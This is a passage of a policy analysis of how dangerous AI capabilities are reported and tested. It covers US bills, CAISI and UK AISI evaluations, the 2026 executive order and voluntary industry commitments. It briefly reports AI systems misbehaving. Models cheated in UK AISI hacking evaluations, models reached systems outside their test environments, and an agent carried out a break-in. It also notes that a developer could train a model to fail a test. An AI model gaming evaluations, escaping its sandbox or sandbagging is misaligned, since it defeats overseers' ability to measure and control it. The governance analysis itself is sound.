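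Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft overrides more state law than the FRONTIER Act and has weaker enforcement. Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agreed that it gives the government less power to write rules and shut models down, but thought a narrower shutdown power might make sense for people who don't trust the president to use it fairly. He also preferred the draft's provisions on auditors' access to information. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the wording on state laws, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

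The AI Incident Reporting Act, a less prominent bill from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, comes closest to coordinated capability disclosure. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and accidents within seven days. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, reports would cover attacks on critical infrastructure, help with weapons and evidence that a model can speed up AI development by itself. The Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers, and could pass reports to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Developers could file an incomplete first report and add to it later, which makes a seven-day deadline realistic. The bill is the only one of these proposals that would clearly have required a prompt report on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

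### How a false or missing report could come to light

Incidents often have victims who can report them. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI announced that its agent was responsible. A hidden capability has no victim until someone misuses it, so the coordinator needs other ways to discover it.

The most direct way to check a developer's report is to repeat the test. CAISI or AISI can compare its own results with the developer's if it gets the same model and tools. It can also compare reports across companies. If four of five leading developers report that their models can attack water plants and the fifth reports nothing, the agency should test the fifth developer's model next. Records from computing providers would help identify models that a company hasn't mentioned. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order also required owners of very large computing clusters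 to report the clusters' location and computing power, so officials could have asked what a cluster was training.

Auditors can look inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would require every developer above its spending and revenue thresholds to have an annual audit. The auditor and the developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it.

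California is creating a similar profession but doesn't yet require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that, under the new rules, auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The law makes registration compulsory from January 2029, although Newsom ordered agencies to move some deadlines up by about a year.

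Requiring developers to report even when they have found nothing alarming would also help. Economists have long argued that a company known to hold a test result gains little by hiding it, because everyone will assume the worst. That reasoning fails if the company can plausibly say it never ran the test. A quarterly form that lists every test, including those that found nothing, would remove this excuse. An employee or auditor could then compare the form with the company's records.

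Proving that a developer lied is harder than proving that its report was wrong, since honest testers may miss a capability. The FRONTIER Act's ban on knowingly false statements covers the public report on each new model and exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Confidential reports would still fall under a general federal law that makes it a crime to lie to the government about something important. Prosecutors would need the original test logs, so a reporting law should require developers to keep them. A developer could also send the coordinator a hash of each log when the test ends, so that any later change to the log could be detected.

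The penalty for hiding a result has to be large enough to deter developers from doing it. Suppose that hiding a result for 90 days is worth $50 million to a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Law | Largest fine in this example | Chance of being caught at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Hiding pays even if discovery is certain |
| FRONTIER Act, 90 days | $90 million | 56% |
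| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 8% |

Actual fines may be much lower than the maximum, while bad publicity or a court order could cost more. But the comparison suggests that California's fine mainly influences companies that already want to comply.

### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that the developers that most need watching may never report voluntarily. The disclosures of 2026 came from companies that wanted a reputation for safety and already had close contact with officials. Nobody can tell from these disclosures how many other findings stayed secret. Voluntary reporting also puts a careful company at a disadvantage if officials delay its model while a silent rival releases its own, whereas a law would place the same burden on both.

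The best argument for voluntary reporting is that a law must define what developers have to report, and nobody yet knows how to do that well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one proposed federal regime for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although several duties depend on the term. There are no agreed tests even for models' hacking and weapons skills. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which officials still hadn't decided four years later which incidents had to be reported. When the terms are vague and the fines are high, lawyers write the reports and include only what the law requires. Under a voluntary system, engineers who trust the recipient may also mention something strange that fits no category, like the encryption findings.

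In American aviation, airlines have to report accidents, while pilots can voluntarily send confidential accounts of mistakes and near-misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to reveal problems that inspectors might never see.

A similar division would suit AI capabilities. The largest developers would have to file test results every quarter and report severe findings within days, with heavy fines for hiding a result. Other reports would be voluntary but would get the same legal protection. The law should never punish developers for what they find, or they will have a reason not to look. Congress may take years to agree on such a law, but CAISI could offer developers information-sharing agreements now.

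## Compared with pre-deployment testing

Under CAISI's existing agreements with the leading American developers, a developer hands over a model before release, and government staff test it themselves to find out what it can do. In coordinated capability disclosure, somebody who already has a result passes it to people who can act on it.

Model M, the imaginary model that could attack a water plant, succeeded in 6 of its developer's 20 attempts. Under a disclosure system, the developer would send that result to the coordinator. If CAISI tested the model, its staff might run 200 attempts, give the model better tools or simulate a different kind of plant. They might find that the developer had underestimated the danger, or that its simulated plant was unrealistically easy to attack. But testing would not by itself inform the water companies.

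| | Pre-deployment testing | Coordinated capability disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually the last weeks before release | As soon as a finder has a result, even during training |
| Who controls the evidence | The tester produces it, but the developer controls access to the model | The finder, unless the law says what a report must contain |
| Skill required | High: testers have to bring out abilities the developer may have missed | Lower for sorting reports, but high for checking them |
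| Cost | Expert staff, computing power and secure facilities for every model | Little for the finder; perhaps $8 million a year for the coordinator, plus defenders' costs |
| Models used only inside the company | Only if the developer invites testers in | Yes, if a test result or a fixed date makes the report due |
| What follows from a bad result | The developer adds safeguards, or delays or restricts the release | Defenders start protecting their systems, whether or not the release goes ahead |

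Testing offers better protection against a careless or dishonest developer, because an outsider can find what the developer missed or left out. But testing has its own sources of error. Testers usually limit how much computing power a model can use on a task, and UK AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and how fast AI seems to be progressing. UK AISI also caught models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. Testers therefore need to report the same supporting detail as developers, plus the computing limit they used.

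Models that never leave the company are harder for outside testers to reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before the company's employees can use a model for practical work, and another before outsiders can. OpenAI has paused training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own standards. It makes these decisions itself, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A testing agreement that takes effect shortly before release would miss these risks, but a quarterly disclosure duty could bring them to the coordinator's attention.

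### Testers as finders

Pre-deployment testing and coordinated disclosure work best in sequence. A government tester who discovers a dangerous ability becomes the finder and reports it to the coordinator, which alerts defenders. Britain did something similar when its National Cyber Security Centre published advice for organisations in response to AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

In the United States, test results can reach other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security led by CAISI. According to NIST, the taskforce began in November 2024 and had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. Evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests, so participating agencies learn of a bad result without waiting for a report, but someone would still have to warn the water companies.

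Testing can also filter out false alarms. In the earlier example of a coordinator with 1,000 reports a year, staff marked about 59 as urgent, of which only 9 were serious. Suppose CAISI repeats the tests behind all 59, confirms nine in ten of the serious cases and clears nine in ten of the false alarms. About 13 urgent cases would remain, of which 8 would be serious. The serious share would rise from about one in seven to three in five, but CAISI would wrongly clear about one serious case. Repeating 59 tests a year would also be a heavy load for CAISI, which had completed only a little over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026.

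Repeating a test also delays warnings. If officials wait 30 days for the result before warning anyone, defenders may be exposed for an extra month. The coordinator can avoid this by sending a provisional warning to the slowest defenders when the repeat test begins, and withdrawing it if the test doesn't confirm the original result. A provisional warning makes more sense for slow work that would be useful anyway, such as replacing old pump controllers, than for an expensive emergency measure like shutting down a plant.

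### How CAISI tests models

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The agreements weren't legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the government couldn't force either company to hand over a model.

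The institute changed its name under the Trump administration but continued testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development when the administration took office. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

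NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't report how many of CAISI's evaluations led a developer to change or delay a model. That count would be a better measure of their value than the total number of evaluations.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, because if an ordinary version refuses to help with a weapon, testers can't tell whether it could have helped. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons without revealing it to the developer. Further tests are allowed after release, when new tools may have made an old model more dangerous.

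CAISI also builds tests with outside companies. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, which uses the centre's new name, Scale tried it on about 30 leading models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored around 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train models on it. Such a test is a quick way to compare companies, but a correct answer doesn't prove that a beginner could make the substance in a laboratory.

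The public may now see less of this work. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model the following month, so the pause either ended quickly or didn't apply to foreign models.

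### AISI and the test of Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it tests models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

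UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test was a 32-step attack across four separate sections of a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The evaluators deliberately made the network vulnerable and gave Kimi K3 initial access. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Another test had 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits, while the leading American models achieved them in 20 of the tasks.

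The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. Its one success in ten attempts proves that the attack is possible, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a company with a capable security team.

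The assessment came out before the weights. It was public rather than private and gave less than eleven days' notice, but defenders learned from it roughly what capabilities attackers were about to gain, and that the most serious threat still came from closed American models.

Testing models from many companies also helps estimate how long attackers will take to catch up, which is the hardest number to estimate in the lead-time model. A single developer can't easily estimate it from its own results. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model that matches the hacking skills of a closed model released in July 2026 will be available to download between November 2026 and February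 2027.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave testing a second route, in which the National Security Agency has the main role. Section 3, in the text published by the White House, sets out these steps:

1. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury, consulting NIST and others, develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides where the threshold for a "covered frontier model" lies.
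3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the model during that time.
5. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get early access.

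The section ends by ruling out any reading of it that would authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get access, not before public release. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. One early draft would have made the scheme compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

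Shortening the government's period of sole access gives testers less time but may help other defenders. If a developer finishes a model 120 days before its planned launch and the government has sole access for the first 90, power companies and software makers get the last 30. Cutting the government's period to 30 days would give them 90. They may need the extra 60 days more than the testers do, since fixing flaws took much longer than finding them in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The government could also let testers and companies work on severe findings at the same time.

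Another part of the order directs CISA to make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing largely missed these small operators at first.

Section 3 doesn't set out what officials should do when a test goes badly. They can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no instruction to warn the operators at risk. The clearinghouse created by the same order handles only individual software flaws.

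### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order doesn't classify the framework, and many people expected to read it. Speaking of unclassified documents in general, a White House official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

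The White House went over the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Uninvited companies learned nothing about its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the government to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had by then previewed it to industry but largely left out open-source developers.

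It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered in practice because the White House had just spent several weeks keeping new American models from British testers.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which skills worried the government. Publishing the length of the review, the criteria for trusted partners and the appeal process would carry neither risk. It would let small companies decide whether to take part and let other governments plan their own tests.

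### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the government had influenced two releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't comply without disabling the models for all customers. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official said the administration had first asked the company, without success, to pause the release.

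Less than two weeks later, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

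OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described this more mildly, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary users.

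OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, below its highest level of hacking risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also said that no benchmark can capture every way of using a model, which was part of its reason for a phased release. Officials may have had more worrying test results, but they haven't published any, so outsiders can't judge whether the restriction was necessary.

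On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, the administration cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Those twelve days gave the 20 companies enough time to scan important software with the new model, but not to repair all the flaws they found.

### Whether voluntary testing amounts to licensing

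The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, though no single step created it. It says officials set a secret standard, influence who gets early access and decide when the public can have a model, and that other companies saw from Anthropic's case what might happen if they refused. The think tank imagines the White House giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democrats, with no public rule against it.

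The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly objects that outsiders won't know the evaluation criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind a decision. According to Tom's Hardware, Cato analyst Juan Londoño said the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the administration answers that the framework is voluntary and aims to balance American leadership in AI with the security of critical infrastructure. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, the chief executive of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large software and AI companies, praises the order as voluntary and phased. OpenAI likewise presented its limited preview as something it had agreed to.

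The order's wording supports the administration less than it might seem to. The licensing clause says only that section 3 doesn't authorise a compulsory system. It doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using other powers, and a later clause explicitly preserves every agency's existing legal authority. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that ignored the framework and then faced export controls would have to challenge those controls on other grounds.

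Such a challenge might succeed. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export" under the relevant regulations. But a court case can take months, and a new model may stay ahead of its rivals for only that long, so a developer would probably give in even if it expected to win.

Two cases in June can't prove that every company now needs permission. The government lifted its restrictions on both developers within weeks, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. However, VandeHei later reported that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several unreleased models, which strengthens the claim because it would be very close to licensing.

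Developers may also be less willing to report alarming results early if they fear being quietly asked to postpone a launch. They would have less to fear if the office receiving warnings had no say over releases, which is another reason to send reports to CAISI rather than the NSA.

### Whether voluntary testing is too weak

Other critics think the government should be able to require testing. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and whistleblower protections. It argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make safety decisions, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

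The voluntary scheme has gaps. A developer can decline to take part or leave when a test becomes inconvenient. The order's benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that excels at designing biological viruses could fall below the threshold. The White House has excluded open-weight models, which nobody can recall after publication. The 30 days count back from a release to partners, so they never begin for a model the developer keeps for itself.

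The tests may also go wrong without anyone outside noticing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The extra assessment would take time, which is a drawback when the whole window is 30 days.

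One objection to compulsory testing is that it would favour large companies that can afford the work, including OpenAI. The Decoder adds that it could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. But the voluntary framework already favours large companies, because they have read it and most smaller ones haven't. A law could reduce the problem by covering only developers that spend very large sums on training. Nearly all of these developers already have testing agreements.

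Another objection is that the science of testing isn't ready. AISI says it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers, and hopes instead to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards. The state of the science is a persuasive argument against writing a pass mark into law. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to submit their models for testing, since testers can improve their methods only on models they can access.

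Supporters of the voluntary approach can also point out that five leading developers have signed up without a law requiring it. Their reasons differed, though, and some may have feared worse treatment if they refused. Cooperation that depends on fear of officials could end when the government changes or when a company decides it can win in court.

A compulsory test with a time limit would address much of both complaints. The largest developers would have to give CAISI access to their models, including powerful ones they use only internally. If the government didn't object within 30 days, the developer could go ahead with the release. An objection would require written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge. The coordinator would already have warned the defenders, whatever the judge decided about the release.

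## Compared with voluntary commitments, from the 2023 White House pledges to the 2026 accord

Since 2023, leading AI developers have signed three sets of voluntary public safety commitments, two at the White House and one at a summit in Seoul. All three address dangerous capabilities to some extent. But a disclosure system must specify details that a general commitment can leave open: who receives a report, what triggers it, how soon it must arrive, what protects the sender, and what happens if nobody sends it.

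### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to sign, on 21 July 2023, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the announcement. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

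The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies made eight commitments:

1. to have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" their models, which means deliberately trying to make them do harm;
2. to work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards;
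3. to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. to publish reports on what their models can and can't do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses;
7. to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

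The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A new model that equalled GPT-4 was therefore exempt from outside testing and public reporting, even if it was the first such model that anyone could download. The virus-design tool in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario would also be exempt because of the word "overall", since it would be worse than a chatbot at nearly everything except designing viruses. The information-sharing commitment doesn't mention particular models, so this limit arguably doesn't apply to it.

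The White House changed the limit for the September signatories, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The new limit covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. It included the next flagship of a company well behind its rivals, but still left out specialised tools.

### The four commitments that bear on disclosure

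| Commitment | Recipient | What makes a report due | Deadline | Protection for the sender | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | "Companies and governments", none named | Nothing specific | None | None | None |
| Public reports | The public | A significant new release | None | The company may withhold results too dangerous to publish | None |
| Outside testing | The company, which then reports to the public | A major release | None for the findings | None | None |
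| Reporting of flaws | The company | An outsider finds a weakness | None | Perhaps a reward, but no legal protection | None |

The information-sharing commitment comes closest to coordinated capability disclosure, because it covers dangerous capabilities and includes governments among the recipients. But the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing. Their one definite task was to set up or join a forum, which "can facilitate" the exchange of information. A company could therefore join a forum and attend its meetings without disclosing any capabilities.

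The commitment on public reports is more concrete and includes the results of safety evaluations. Companies may leave out results about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. This exception is sensible because a detailed account could help attackers, but companies don't have to give the omitted results to a government instead, so a company could keep its most alarming result to itself without breaking the commitment. Companies also don't have to report on models they use only internally. The commitment sets no deadline, so OpenAI didn't break it by publishing GPT-4o's system card almost three months after the model's release.

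Under the 2023 White House pledges, outside testers were to examine many of the important risks, including whether a model could help with weapons or hacking and whether it could copy itself, but they would give their findings to the company that had hired them. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Under the promise to encourage reports of flaws, outsiders may be rewarded, but they have no one else to turn to if the company ignores them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies' protections for outside researchers unclear and uneven. A researcher who breaks a model's safeguards to reveal a capability may worry that the company will sue.

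### What the companies did

In 2023 Anthropic described an early attempt to carry out the information-sharing commitment. It was piloting a "responsible disclosure process" with other laboratories, similar to the one for software flaws, through which developers would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. It promised to share what it learned with governments. Anthropic didn't name the other laboratories in its account or specify when a report would be due. The pilot was meant to help developers fix their own models, so it suited problems such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' products, but it wouldn't alert others at risk, such as the operators of a water plant. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in writing to a similar exchange.

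Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. They turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. These totals include matters such as student training, so the individual indicators are a better measure of disclosure.

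| What the researchers looked for | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Publicly reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Has outsiders red-team its models | 8 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Publishes safety evaluations | 5 |
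| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. All 16 met the indicator for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it.

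The study's count of two companies sharing information with government could be too low. A company that privately warned an agency about a dangerous capability would rightly keep quiet about it, and so would get no credit in the study. A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. The companies had never promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reports.

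The figure could also be too high as a measure of capability reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. These agreements show that a channel existed, but not that either company had reported a dangerous capability through it. By the same rule, Google and Microsoft would probably have earned the point in 2026, when they signed testing agreements with CAISI.

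The commitments' vague wording made scoring harder. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting and required evidence of sharing beyond it. Neither reading clearly contradicts the commitment's text. The study also gives two different average scores for the protection of model weights, 17% in one place and 23% in another. Both are low, and weak protection matters for disclosure because the theft of a model ends the defenders' lead time.

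The study can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because it doesn't compare that behaviour with what they would have done without the commitments. It is equally unclear whether the commitments led to the disclosures of 2026. When Anthropic warned officials about Mythos, and when it and OpenAI reported weaknesses in encryption, they did what the 2023 text encourages, but they went far beyond what it requires and had other reasons to act, including their reputations and their dealings with the government.

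### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledges or were about to reaffirm much of their content. The newcomers included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Elon Musk's xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

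*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under it, companies would assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one, including, in the extreme, not developing or deploying the model at all.

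These commitments contain a trigger and a serious consequence, which the 2023 list lacked. But the company chooses the threshold, judges whether its model has reached it and applies the consequence to itself. The company doesn't have to tell anyone when its model reaches a threshold. The only firm date was for publishing the framework.

The Seoul text handles reporting to government better than the White House list does. It says that companies should still give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish. But it again includes the words "as appropriate", which leave the decision to the company.

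A company that discovers a dangerous capability might tell its home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI might tell the US government and Zhipu might tell the Chinese government, but neither would have to tell the British government. A coordinator could pass the warning on, but the commitments don't create that role.

The signatories also promised to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but again did not say how a company should respond. xAI had been a signatory for more than a year when Rich Barton-Cooper sent it a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

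### The accord of September 2026

Before companies made their third set of promises, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had caused incidents by reaching systems outside their test environments, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed that third set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

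The accord is one page long. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes much of it, each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into technical systems.
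2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This system could help with disclosure, because a developer can't report a capability it hasn't noticed. The first layer requires companies to look for dangerous capabilities during training, months before a release. The fourth layer gives staff who find such a capability a way to reach directors when managers don't want to hear about it.

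But the findings stay with the company, its auditor and its board. Nothing in the accord obliges anyone to report to government. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal analysis, finds that it has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't set qualifications for auditors, say how they should test or require anyone to publish their reports. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, welcomed the audits but wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

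On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set some dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
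| By 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or doesn't, but none is a deadline for reporting a capability. The meeting also touched on the recent encryption discoveries, which companies had begun reporting to officials in the summer, before the accord existed.

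A company can comply fully with the accord without involving the government at all. Officials may still learn of a dangerous capability in other ways, such as through CAISI's testing agreements or the quarterly summaries that California requires.

### What voluntary commitments can achieve

Governments can arrange voluntary commitments quickly. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, and seven companies had signed by late July. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, had not become law five months after its introduction. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) argued at the time that the commitments provided some accountability while slower, binding rules moved through government.

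Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in more countries than a national law can. No American statute could have compelled companies in China, France and the United Arab Emirates to publish safety frameworks, but all three countries had signatories in Seoul. Voluntary commitments also let companies try different methods before one becomes compulsory. Anthropic's 2023 pilot was reasonable for this purpose, because nobody knew then what a good disclosure process for AI would look like. According to Mondaq's analysis, a general requirement for effective controls and independent tests may also stay useful longer than a detailed technical rule.

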